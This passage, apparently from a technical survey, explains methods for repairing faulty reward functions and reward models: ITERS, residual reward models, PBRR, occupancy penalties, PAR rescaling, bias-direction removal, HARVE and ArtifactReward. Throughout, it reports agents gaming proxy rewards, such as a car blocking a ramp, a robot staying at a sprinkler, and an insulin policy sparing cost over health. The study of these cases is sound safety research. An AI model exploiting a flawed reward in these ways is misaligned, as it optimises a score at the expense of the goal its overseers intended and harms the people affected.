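|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, 5 by 5 | cost of turning | four turns in a row | 0.1 | 3 |
| Four-lane highway | cost of changing lanes | more than two lane changes in five steps | 2 | 123.33 |
| Shop inventory | cost of deliveries | more than five orders in a week | 0.5 | 4.34 |

With the best λ, the agents in the gridworld and the shop performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. On the highway, the researchers counted lane changes instead, because overall scores differed little between agents trained on the two rewards. The count fell to the level of an agent trained on the true reward. This shows that the agent gave up the marked behaviour, but it is weak evidence of how much the driving improved.

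The number of marks needed depended on how many forms the fault could take. Turning on the spot always looks the same, so three marks were enough for the network to recognise it. A car can weave between lanes at many speeds, in many positions and in different traffic, so the network needed about forty times as many.

The choice of λ mattered in all three environments. In the gridworld, 0.01 and 0.05 were too weak to correct the agent within 50 rounds. The largest value, 0.2, worked more slowly than 0.1. Gajcin and colleagues attribute this to penalties so strong that they also discouraged good behaviour. In the shop, 0.1 and 0.2 reached the target more slowly than 0.5, while 0.01 improved on the faulty reward but did not reach the target. On the highway, neither 0.5 nor 1 reduced lane changes enough. The best values differ by a factor of 20 across the environments. The researchers found them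 by hand, comparing results against the true reward, which a real user would not have.

In these tests, a program instead of a person marked the trajectories according to the rules in the table and supplied an explanation that exactly matched the fault. A real user might overlook a bad stretch or blame the wrong feature, and either mistake would produce 10,000 misleading examples. People may also change their standards as the agent improves, as they did with the virtual dog, and mark behaviour they had earlier accepted.

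Gajcin and colleagues did not compare ITERS with any other method, arguing that earlier methods assumed feedback that agrees with the environment's reward. But the system of Christiano and colleagues does not assume this, since it needs no written reward. Comparing the two would have shown whether correcting a faulty reward takes less human effort than learning a new one from scratch.

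## Can a faulty reward function be repaired from a few human preferences?

Two research groups have since compared repairing a reward with learning one from scratch. Both repair the existing reward, or proxy, by adding a corrective term g trained on people's preferences. The repaired reward can express any true reward, because g can equal the difference between the true reward and the proxy. Repair needs less feedback than learning from scratch only when that difference is simpler than the true reward. If the proxy is wrong in many unrelated ways, g may be as hard to learn as a whole reward.

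### Completing a robot's reward

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to robots. The starting reward, called the prior, can be a hand-written formula, code written by a language model, or a reward learned from demonstrations. An ensemble of three small networks learns g from comparisons of short clips. Each network takes the state, the action and the prior's value as inputs. A final function keeps each output between −1 and 1, which stops g from overwhelming the prior but also prevents it from cancelling an error larger than 1 per step. The method therefore scales down any prior whose values vary too widely.

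The main tests used eight simulated tasks with ten runs each, and a program labelled the clips according to the true reward. Residual reward models (RRMs) with any of the three kinds of prior learned faster than PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns the whole reward from comparisons. In the two tasks where Cao and colleagues trained agents on the prior alone, success never rose above 60%, while the full method reached 100%.

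Using a prior greatly reduced the feedback needed. With 500 comparisons instead of 5,000, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while RRMs with a hand-written or language-model prior stayed at 85% or more. The prior also protected against bad labels. On a button-pressing task with 10% of the labels flipped, an RRM with a hand-written prior succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 16% for a method without a prior. With 15% flipped, the rates were 46% and 2%.

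On the button task, an RRM built on a reward learned from demonstrations reached 100% success, while continuing to train that same reward network on preferences stalled at 20%. Cao and colleagues found that the training signal almost vanished when they switched from the demonstration objective to the preference objective. An RRM avoids this switch because its prior stays fixed.

One experiment reversed the sign of a hand-written prior, so that it rewarded moving away from the goal. The RRM still learned to press the button every time. The prior was small enough for g to outweigh it, and because g takes the prior's value as an input, g could learn that low values go with preferred behaviour. On a door-unlocking task, however, the RRM with the reversed prior learned more slowly than PEBBLE, which has no prior.

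Five volunteers supplied 400 comparisons for a window-opening task, and the RRM again learned faster than PEBBLE. The interface showed each clip's total reward as a hint when two clips were hard to tell apart, so the volunteers' labels were not fully independent of the true reward. The researchers also trained policies in simulation, with automatic labels, and ran them on a physical robot arm. On the hardest task, picking up a cube and carrying it to a target, the RRM policy succeeded 85% of the time after 600,000 training steps and 95% after 800,000. PEBBLE's policy never succeeded. On a pushing task, the RRM policy succeeded 70% of the time and PEBBLE's 50% after 600,000 steps, but the difference narrowed to 95% against 90% after 800,000.

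The prior for both tasks rewarded the hand for approaching the cube and ignored the target. Unlike an agent that has learned to block a ramp, an agent that follows this incomplete reward ends up well placed to learn the rest of the task.

### Comparing the agent with a reference policy

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) for proxies that lead the agent badly astray. Besides the proxy, it needs a reference policy, which need not be good. In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current repaired reward, which at first is just the proxy. It then runs this policy and the reference policy, and pairs every trajectory from one with every trajectory from the other. A person marks the better trajectory in each pair, and PBRR retrains g from scratch on all the comparisons so far.

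A gridworld experiment shows why the reference policy matters. A robot should water all the tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried an RRM here, the robot went straight to the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. The RRM learned only from comparisons between the robot's own trajectories, and those that visited more of the three tomatoes were always preferred. So g learned to reward that corner of the grid, and the robot never explored the rest. PBRR's reference policy waters three other tomatoes, so its trajectories include tomatoes that the robot misses.

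### How the loss decides what to correct

A comparison reveals that the gap between two scores is wrong, but not which score to change. PBRR settles this with a three-part loss. It first splits the pairs into those that the original proxy ranked as the person did and those that it misranked. The split ignores g, so a pair never changes group during training. Writing g(A) for the discounted sum of g along trajectory A, the loss is

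preference loss
+ λ₁ · average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] over correctly ranked pairs
+ λ₂ · average of g(preferred trajectory)² over misranked pairs.

The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the repaired reward. Alone, it would change scores even where the proxy is right, because widening the gap between two correctly ranked trajectories makes the observed choice more probable. The second part discourages this by penalizing any correction to a correctly ranked pair. This assumes that a proxy that ranks two trajectories correctly also scores them correctly, though it can rank them correctly for the wrong reason.

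The third part decides which score moves when the proxy is wrong. Suppose the proxy gives a trajectory that blocks the ramp 10 and one that merges 8, but the person prefers merging. The proxy gives this choice a probability of σ(8 − 10) = 0.12, for a preference loss of 2.13. There are two simple repairs:

- Raising merging by 4 makes the scores 12 and 10. The probability of the person's choice becomes σ(2) = 0.88.
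- Lowering blocking by 4 makes the scores 8 and 6. The probability is again 0.88.

Both repairs cut the preference loss to 0.13, so that loss does not favour either. But the third part penalises the square of the correction to the preferred trajectory, which is merging. If this is the only misranked pair, raising merging adds a penalty of λ₂ · 4² = 16λ₂, while lowering blocking adds none. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set both λs to 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs. With 100 such pairs, λ₂ is 0.1 and raising merging adds 1.6 to the loss. With 10,000, it adds only 0.016. The bias towards lowering scores therefore weakens as the number of comparisons grows, which lets g raise the reward of behaviour that the proxy underrates.

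If the two trajectories share some steps, lowering the reward for those steps would also change the score for merging. The penalty therefore pushes the correction towards steps where the trajectories differ, such as sitting still on the ramp. However, it applies only to the total, so a positive error on one step can offset a negative error on another.

Lowering the bad score also helps the agent explore. Suppose the proxy scores option A at 10, B at 8 and C at 5, but B is actually the best and A the worst. The agent picks A, the reference policy picks C, and the person prefers C. Lowering A's score to 4 leaves B with the highest score, so the agent picks B, the best option, next. Raising C's score to 11 would make the agent copy the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that PBRR needs only one comparison in problems of this kind, whereas drawing pairs at random from n options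 takes n/2 comparisons on average.

The same reasoning shows that PBRR can get stuck if we add an option D that is better than B but has a proxy value of 3. After the first correction, the agent picks B, and the person prefers B to C. The proxy already ranked those two correctly, so g doesn't change and the agent never tries D.

### The test environments

Three of PBRR's four test environments come from Pan and colleagues, who built nine faulty proxies for traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave a goal the wrong weight, some measured it in the wrong way, and one measured it in only part of the road network. With five of the nine, agents with larger neural networks earned less true reward, and for four of those proxies the drop was sudden. In the pandemic simulator, for example, these agents imposed restrictions before infections were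 visible. This was good for health and the economy, but the proxy did not include its political drawbacks. In Riverraid, an agent rewarded for surviving without shooting still scored well, since the plane earned points for each checkpoint it passed.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced Riverraid with the tomato gridworld, which dates from 2017. They also reversed the roles of health and cost in the insulin simulator. Pan and colleagues had used health risk as the proxy and cost as the true reward, to represent a patient who struggles to pay. The PBRR tests use cost as the proxy and health as the true reward.

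| Environment | Fault in the proxy | What the agent learns | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Control | velocity replaces commute time | to block the ramp | imitates a few runs of a human-driver model | 361 |
| Pandemic Mitigation | political cost is missing | to keep strict lockdowns when infections are low | imitates real government policies | 6,241 |
| Glucose Monitoring | cost replaces health | to save money at the patient's expense | imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
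| Tomato gridworld | the sprinkler earns reward | to stay at the sprinkler | waters three tomatoes | 361 |

### What PBRR achieved

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with five alternatives. The first was a version of Christiano and colleagues' system, which learned the whole reward and asked about the pairs on which its five reward models disagreed most. The second learned the whole reward and used a penalty to keep the policy near the states that the reference policy visits. The third was an RRM, and the fourth was an RRM with the same penalty. The fifth used no preferences and relied on the penalty to make the faulty proxy safe.

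After two rounds, PBRR earned far more true reward than every alternative in three of the four environments. In Traffic Control, it only matched the version of Christiano's system. By the end of training, no alternative beat PBRR in any environment, and PBRR had outperformed its reference policy in all four. Its results were steadier in every environment except Glucose Monitoring. Other methods often got worse as they received more comparisons, so a user who could not measure the true reward would not know when to stop.

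The gridworld shows how learning a reward from scratch can go wrong. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. But in the 1,800 comparisons used to train Christiano's system, trajectories with more visits to tomatoes usually won, so the system learned to reward every visit and the robot settled on a single tomato.

These results average three runs per method. The researchers later added six runs each of PBRR and the alternatives that use preferences, though with fewer rounds outside the gridworld. In every environment except Traffic Control, PBRR was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round, and no alternative was significantly better than PBRR in any environment once the comparisons had begun. Requiring only one good round is a lenient test, but the lack of any significant result against PBRR supports the overall ranking.

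Whether the repair takes only a few preferences depends on the environment. Two rounds take 722 comparisons each in Traffic Control and the gridworld, 3,042 in Glucose Monitoring and 12,482 in Pandemic Mitigation. These totals overstate the variety of the feedback, because each trajectory appears in many pairs. The 6,241 pairs in a pandemic round come from 158 trajectories, which a consistent judge could rank with about a thousand comparisons.

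A program, not a person, made each of these judgements, drawing the label at random from the Bradley-Terry model using the true reward. People would find the trajectories hard to judge. In Glucose Monitoring, each can cover 1,920 five-minute steps, or almost a week of insulin doses. The noise in real judgements could matter too. In the gridworld, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made the labels noisier, so that a pair previously labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time. PBRR performed worse, although a much smaller increase in noise had no effect.

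### Which parts of the method matter

PBRR became less stable and earned less true reward in all four environments when the ordinary preference loss replaced the three-part loss. In the gridworld, g then raised the reward of whatever the reference policy did, so the robot copied that policy and ignored the other tomatoes. Even with the three-part loss, the RRMs matched PBRR's efficiency only in Traffic Control. The loss and the choice of comparisons therefore both contribute, but the Traffic Control results offer little evidence that PBRR's choice of comparisons is better.

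The two penalties added to the loss are partly interchangeable. Removing either one alone worsened results only in Pandemic Mitigation, where the penalty on correctly ranked pairs mattered more, and in Glucose Monitoring, where the penalty on preferred trajectories did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also replaced half of the comparisons with pairs in which both trajectories came from the current policy. This worsened early results in the gridworld and in Pandemic Mitigation, though in Pandemic Mitigation this version eventually outperformed the original.

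The loss suits proxies that err by overrating behaviour, but the researchers also tested PBRR on proxies with other faults. When the gridworld proxy punished the robot for watering three of the nine tomatoes, PBRR still came close to the best result but needed more comparisons. In the traffic test, PBRR needed one round to repair a proxy that had no reward for speed. A third test cut the pandemic proxy's penalty for critical cases to a twentieth. That proxy still overrates behaviour by the paper's definition, so the test adds little evidence about how PBRR handles other kinds of error.

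Replacing the reference policy with an untrained one, which acts more or less at random, barely changed the results. The reference policy seems to matter for the variety of behaviour it adds to the comparisons, and much less for its quality. PBRR does, however, need a proxy reward that already contains useful information. When it started from a randomly initialised network instead of a designed reward, it never came close to the best result in the gridworld. Without a useful proxy, the researchers recommend learning from scratch.

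### Training longer on the repaired reward

A repaired reward might work only for the policy trained alongside it. To test this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards from different random starting points. In Traffic Control, Pandemic Mitigation and Glucose Monitoring, these policies performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward.

The researchers then trained policies on the repaired rewards for longer than PBRR had during the repair. Performance held steady in Traffic Control and improved in Pandemic Mitigation. In Glucose Monitoring it eventually declined through overoptimisation, which also occurs with reward models for language. The researchers advise training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. The repair's validity therefore depends partly on the length of training, and a better optimiser could reach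 the point of decline in fewer steps.

### What the theorems guarantee

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved two kinds of result about PBRR. One is an upper limit on its *regret*, the true reward lost by following the chosen policies instead of the best one. Over T rounds, total regret grows no faster than about √T, so running 100 times as many rounds cuts the limit on average regret per round to roughly a tenth. The proof assumes that a trajectory's true return is a weighted sum of known features and that preference labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

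The bound also requires an extra check in each round. The algorithm keeps a list of every policy that could still be the best. If comparing the current policy with the reference policy would provide too little information, it compares the two listed policies whose difference is most uncertain. Nobody can maintain such a list for large neural networks, so the main experiments left out the check, and the regret bound does not cover the version tested. The researchers ran the full algorithm on three random problems with six states and 729 possible policies each. Regret grew more slowly than √T, but only after they narrowed the algorithm's margins of uncertainty. With the margins from the theorem, the algorithm could not rule out any policy in any feasible run.

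The second result applies to PBRR without the extra check. Once the policy stops changing between rounds, it earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the labels are free of noise and follow each trajectory's regret, which is how far its actions fell short of the best available ones, added up over the steps. It also assumes that PBRR compares every trajectory the two policies can produce, that g fits every label, and that training finds the best policy for the repaired reward.

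Under these conditions, the best policy for the repaired reward has zero regret under that reward, so none of its trajectories has more regret than any trajectory of the reference policy. The repaired reward agrees with every label, and the labels are based on true regret, so the same holds for true regret. On average, the new policy therefore loses no more true reward than the reference policy.

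The experiments met few of these conditions. Their labels were drawn at random based on total reward, because calculating regret took too much computation, and they covered only a sample of trajectories. The theorem explains why comparing with a reference policy makes sense, but the evidence that the method works well comes only from the experiments. An untrained reference policy worked well in practice, even though a guarantee of matching such a policy is almost useless.

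### Restricting the policy instead

Laidlaw and colleagues leave the faulty reward as it is and restrict the policy. The correlation they assume between the proxy and the true reward breaks down when the agent reaches situations that the reference policy rarely visits, such as a car standing on a ramp indefinitely. The agent therefore maximises

proxy return − λ · √χ²(μ ‖ μ_ref).

Here μ is the policy's *occupancy measure*, the share of its time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of μ/μ_ref − 1 over the states and actions the new policy visits. If the new policy visits a situation a hundred times as often as the reference policy, the ratio there is 100. A KL penalty would use the logarithm of that ratio, about 4.6, and so penalise situations that are rare under the reference policy far less.

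The usual penalty for language models compares the probabilities of actions rather than the situations they lead to, so it can miss harm that builds up over a long task. For example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a language model that gives a single response.

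Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the gain in true reward. If the proxy's correlation with the true reward is r, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

with each gain measured over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the reward concerned. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1.5. With χ² = 4, the true gain is at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.375. With χ² = 9, the bracket becomes 1.5 − 1.8, and the theorem no longer rules out a loss. It also says nothing about a policy that enters situations the reference policy never reaches.

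The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. For each kind of penalty, it shows the best version tested.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
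| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty prevented reward hacking in all four environments. In Glucose it closed about 86% of the performance gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but in Pandemic it closed only 21%. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a real user could not do.

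The penalty also depends on a good estimate of how often each policy visits each situation, which comes from a separate network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that this network had been trained too little and that the resulting policies still entered situations the reference policy never visits. More training greatly reduced such visits. They also changed the objective so that the policy maximises its return under the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This improved worst-case results while keeping the true reward competitive, but a user still has to choose the correlation.

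The occupancy penalty needs no human labels, so it takes less human effort than repairing the reward when a good reference policy exists. With the weaker reference policies in most of the PBRR tests, it did worse than reward repair, even though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the true reward to choose its settings. A strong penalty keeps the agent close to a poor policy, but weakening it lets the agent exploit the proxy again. PBRR uses the reference policy only as a source of comparisons, so the agent can depart from it, but any departure then depends on g being right.

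## How are the scores of reward models corrected when training language and image models?

Researchers usually train language and image models with a learned reward model, rather than the hand-written formula that reward repair starts from. They can correct the reward model's scores without retraining it by rescaling them, removing a known bias from its internal calculations, or adding a separate model that detects a known fault.

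### Limiting how much a high score counts

Applying an increasing function to a reward model's scores leaves its ranking of responses unchanged but can change what a policy learns, because training under a KL penalty depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, looked for the function that best fits the purpose of training. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. Suppose the aim is to answer as the reference policy would, but only with good responses. By Bayes' rule, each response should then have a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · P(good). Training produces a policy proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(reward/β),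 so with β = 1 the two match if

reward = log σ(r − r_ref).

Subtracting r_ref on its own is potential-based shaping, since it lowers the score of every response to a prompt by the same amount. Also applying the log-sigmoid function changes the outcome. Suppose the reward model predicts that people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by ten, while training on the transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01.

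The transformation also helps when a policy has to score well on two reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both models has the same total raw score as a response that beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The sum of the transformed scores favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, Wang and colleagues found that policies trained on transformed scores improved more for a given KL divergence, as measured by models not used in training.

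The log-sigmoid levels off for good responses but keeps falling for bad ones. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. They call the result Preference As Reward (PAR):

reward = average of σ(r − r_ref) over the reference responses.

The reference responses come from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. One per prompt worked about as well as ten.

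A response that scores the same as the reference gets a PAR reward of 0.50, and one that scores a point higher gets 0.73. Going from four points above the reference to five raises the reward by only 0.011, from 0.982 to 0.993. With β = 0.1, that last point would make a response about 22,000 times as likely under the raw score, but only 1.12 times as likely under PAR.

PAR can't correct a wrong ranking. If a bad response scores five points above the reference and a good one scores four, their PAR rewards are 0.993 and 0.982, so the bad response still gets the higher reward. If the scores are one and zero points above the reference instead, the gap in PAR reward is about twenty times as large.

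PAR can, however, change which policy is best, because training compares policies by their average score. Suppose that, relative to the reference, one policy scores 10 on half of the prompts and −2 on the rest, while another scores 3 on all of them. The first has the higher average raw score, 4 against 3. Under PAR the averages are 0.56 and 0.95, so the second policy ranks higher.

Fu and colleagues compared several transformations of the reward scores by training Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with each. Another language model compared the trained models' responses with those from before reinforcement learning, adjusting for length. After one pass through the training data, the PAR policy won 70.8% of the comparisons, the log-sigmoid policy 47.6% and the policy trained on raw scores 0.1%. Rescaling the scores by the lowest and highest seen so far gave 67.0%, so much of the benefit may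 come from keeping the reward between 0 and 1 rather than from the shape of the sigmoid. During a second pass, however, the win rate declined with rescaling but stayed high with PAR.

The raw scores were unlikely to do well in this comparison because the KL penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.005. In a separate test using raw scores, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate.

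Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to its effect on the critic, a network that predicts returns during training and becomes unstable when rewards are very large. PAR helped less under GRPO, a training method without a critic. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, finished GRPO training with a win rate of 84% using raw scores and 81% using PAR. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on preference comparisons without a reward model, often matched or beat PAR.

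PAR also did little to raise the best win rate during training. It mainly kept the policy from getting worse afterwards, so it matters less exactly when training stops. The PAR reward matched the judge's win rates only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference. Beyond that, a policy can still earn slightly more reward without raising its win rate.

### Giving equally good responses the same reward

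Bounded scores still differ between equally good responses. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. One reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. A policy trained on these scores learns to prefer one correct answer to another for no good reason, and it can exploit the reward model's similarly arbitrary preferences about style.

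One method puts responses into groups and gives every response in a group the same reward. To decide which score differences to ignore, it runs the reward model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. It uses the spread of the resulting scores to estimate the model's uncertainty, and forms the groups from that estimate.

In one experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues mixed a reward for following instructions with an irrelevant reward for style. Policies trained on the raw mixture favoured style at the expense of the instructions, while those trained on grouped rewards still followed the instructions. In a more realistic test with existing reward models, grouping never did significantly worse than raw scores on instruction-following and mathematics, and often did much better.

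Grouping also erases some real differences in quality. It cannot reverse a wrong ranking, and at best makes the two scores equal. For example, the same reward model gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who did not win that year, which was half a point higher than its score for Farah.

### Removing a known bias from the reward model

A correction can target a particular feature that a reward model favours, such as length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for several such biases. Four were recent models ranked near the top of a public leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model based on the DeBERTa network.

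A reward model converts a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, h, and its last layer, the *reward head*, combines these into a score. To find how the model represents length, the researchers gave it long and short versions of the same answers, averaged h over each set and took the difference between the averages. Scaled to unit length, this difference is a direction p. The correction removes some or all of h's component along p:

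corrected h = h − α(p · h)p.

With α = 1, the correction removes the whole component of h along p. For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the corrected h is (0, 4). Finding a direction took about 500 examples for most datasets, and the reward model needed no further training.

To measure length bias, Fein and colleagues counted how often each reward model scored a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above a wrong one. The correct solution was either concise, at 171 words on average, or padded to 477. The older model chose the correct solution 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% when it was padded. The newer models had the opposite bias, probably because their developers had trained them not to reward length. One of them, from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 81% on concise solutions to 56% on padded ones. The correction raised its accuracy on padded solutions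 to 76% and barely changed its accuracy on concise ones. The correction lowered the older model's accuracy on padded solutions to 47%, because without its bias towards length that model could not tell right solutions from wrong ones.

The reward models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. After the correction, such phrases changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +3.6 points. But a reward model that recognises the right answer should score it higher when it is stated directly, and the correction also made this less likely. Depending on the test, the newer models did so 85% to 100% of the time before the correction and 55% to 77% of the time afterwards.

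Removing a direction completely can discard useful information. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on statements of low, medium or high confidence, and measured how strongly a model's preference for high confidence correlated with answering the question correctly. In one model, full removal raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while half removal left it unchanged.

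All five models also had a position bias, meaning their accuracy depended on where the correct answer appeared in a list of options. The correction greatly reduced this bias in the older model on some tests, but had only a slight effect on most of the newer models.

The corrections reduced general performance only slightly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length, position and uncertainty corrections combined. The length correction also improved best-of-64 selection on general chat prompts for four of the five models. However, the researchers had to find a new direction for those prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics, so a correction may need new examples for each kind of task.

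Two biases remained, the first of which was sycophancy, a preference for answers that agree with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise judged correctly. Removing a direction for agreement did not solve this. On mathematics questions, it raised the Allen Institute model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%, and cut its agreement with helpful suggestions, on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, from 96% to 28%. The second bias was a weak preference for the writing styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues argue that removing a single direction cannot correct it, because style is too closely tied to content.

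Correcting one bias can also make a policy exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for length. Its responses shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but it expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty did not change accuracy. When Lamparth and colleagues retested the length correction of Fein and colleagues with best-of-n, it still helped four of the five reward models. Neither group trained a policy on scores corrected this way, which would be a harder test of the correction.

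### Finding the bias from examples that fooled the model

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit the reward head instead of h. The head is a list of weights w, and the score is w · h. Their method removes from w its component along several directions at once:

corrected w = w − αPw,

where P is the matrix that picks out the component along those directions. For the same directions and the same α, this gives exactly the same scores as editing h, because removing a direction from either list has the same effect on the product w · h. The two methods differ in where the directions come from.

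Fein and colleagues chose a feature and wrote examples with and without it, whereas Liu and colleagues started from the reward model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues built a test of 1,203 pairs of responses, one good and one flawed, and many of the pairs concern law and compliance. In the legal and policy pairs, the two responses have nearly the same length. The flaws include invented authority, missing steps in an argument and the removal of necessary caveats. For each reward model, they selected the three or four types of flaw that it handled worst and kept the training pairs in which it preferred the flawed response. They then averaged the difference in h between the flawed and good responses for each type to get one direction per type.

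The values of α ranged from 1.1 to 2.5. When α is above 1, the edit reverses the effect of a direction instead of just removing it. At α = 1.25, for example, a direction that used to add 1 to a score now subtracts 0.25.

The edit made all eight reward models better at rejecting the targeted flaws in new pairs, by 15 to 36 percentage points. Retraining the models on ordinary comparisons mixed with the same kind of pairs gained at most 17 points. On the other flaws, the paper's text reports an improvement for every model, but its table shows small declines for three of the eight. Scores on RM-Bench, a more general test, rose for seven models, although the researchers had also considered that test when choosing α. The researchers have not yet used an edited reward model to train a policy or select responses, so it is unclear whether the gains persist under optimisation.

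### Adding a separate model for one fault

Some faults are hard to correct because they barely affect a reward model's score. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained Janus-Pro, a model that generates images from text. They used three rewards: a human preference score, an object detector that checks for the things named in the prompt, and a model that judges whether the image fits the prompt. The preference score led to garish colours, and the other two led to plain scenes centred on the objects. All three also led to structural errors such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Combining the preference score with the detector made training more stable but did not remove these errors.

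To test whether existing rewards could detect such errors, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one error-free image and one that contained an error. The best existing reward scored the error-free image higher 68% of the time, counting ties as half. The preference score did so 53% of the time, little better than chance, and the object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

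Hong and colleagues therefore built a separate reward model, ArtifactReward, from about 200 labelled images. It uses an existing model that can answer questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and leaves its weights unchanged. Only the question changes. A program starts with a simple question about unrealistic artifacts, collects the images that the model misjudges and has a language model rewrite the question in light of those mistakes. It keeps the versions that work best and repeats the process. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no", meaning that it sees no artifacts:

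ArtifactReward = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

It reached 80% on the 202 pairs. Hong and colleagues then added it to each of the existing rewards and retrained the image generator. The table shows an automatic judge's scores for the larger version of Janus-Pro, which scored 0.55 on both measures before any of this training.

| Existing reward | Realism without ArtifactReward | Realism with it | Aesthetic score without it | Aesthetic score with it |
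|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Object detector | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Fit with the prompt | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Preference and detector | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| All three and a question-answering model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Realism rose in every case, and most for the preference score, which on its own had made images less realistic than before training. Aesthetic scores usually fell, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. If the judge, like the preference score, rates vivid images higher, part of that fall may not reflect worse images.

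### How much must someone know about the fault?

Rescaling requires the least knowledge. Someone using PAR has to choose reference responses and assume that scores far above theirs are unreliable, but doesn't need to know what the reward model gets wrong. Grouping relies on the reward model's uncertainty to identify meaningless score differences, so it offers little protection against an error the model makes consistently.

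The method of Fein and colleagues requires someone to name the bias and produce examples that differ in little besides that feature. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida also start from a list of known biases in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, then suppress the individual neurons whose activity is most closely tied to them. HARVE can work without a description of the feature, but someone must know which response is better in cases where the reward model chose the worse one. ArtifactReward needs people who can recognise the fault and label a few hundred examples.

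Apart from rescaling and grouping, all of these methods depend on someone noticing the fault first. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* automates this step by having an AI system propose possible flaws and test whether the reward model favours them. The researchers planted biases to check how many the search would find. The search can still miss faults that the AI system never proposes.

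## How does an ensemble of reward models make exploitation harder?

An ensemble can guard against a fault that nobody has noticed if some of its reward models don't have it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) suggested combining several rewards by taking their average, their minimum or a quantile. The rewards could be different proxies for the same goal or separate physical implementations of the same formula. The paper also warned that some bad behaviour might raise all the rewards together.

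### A written reward as evidence

A year later, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) described a robot that plans for many possible rewards at once. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass. She has only those kinds of ground in mind. After she deploys the robot, it comes to a field of lava and drives straight through, because her reward has no penalty for lava.

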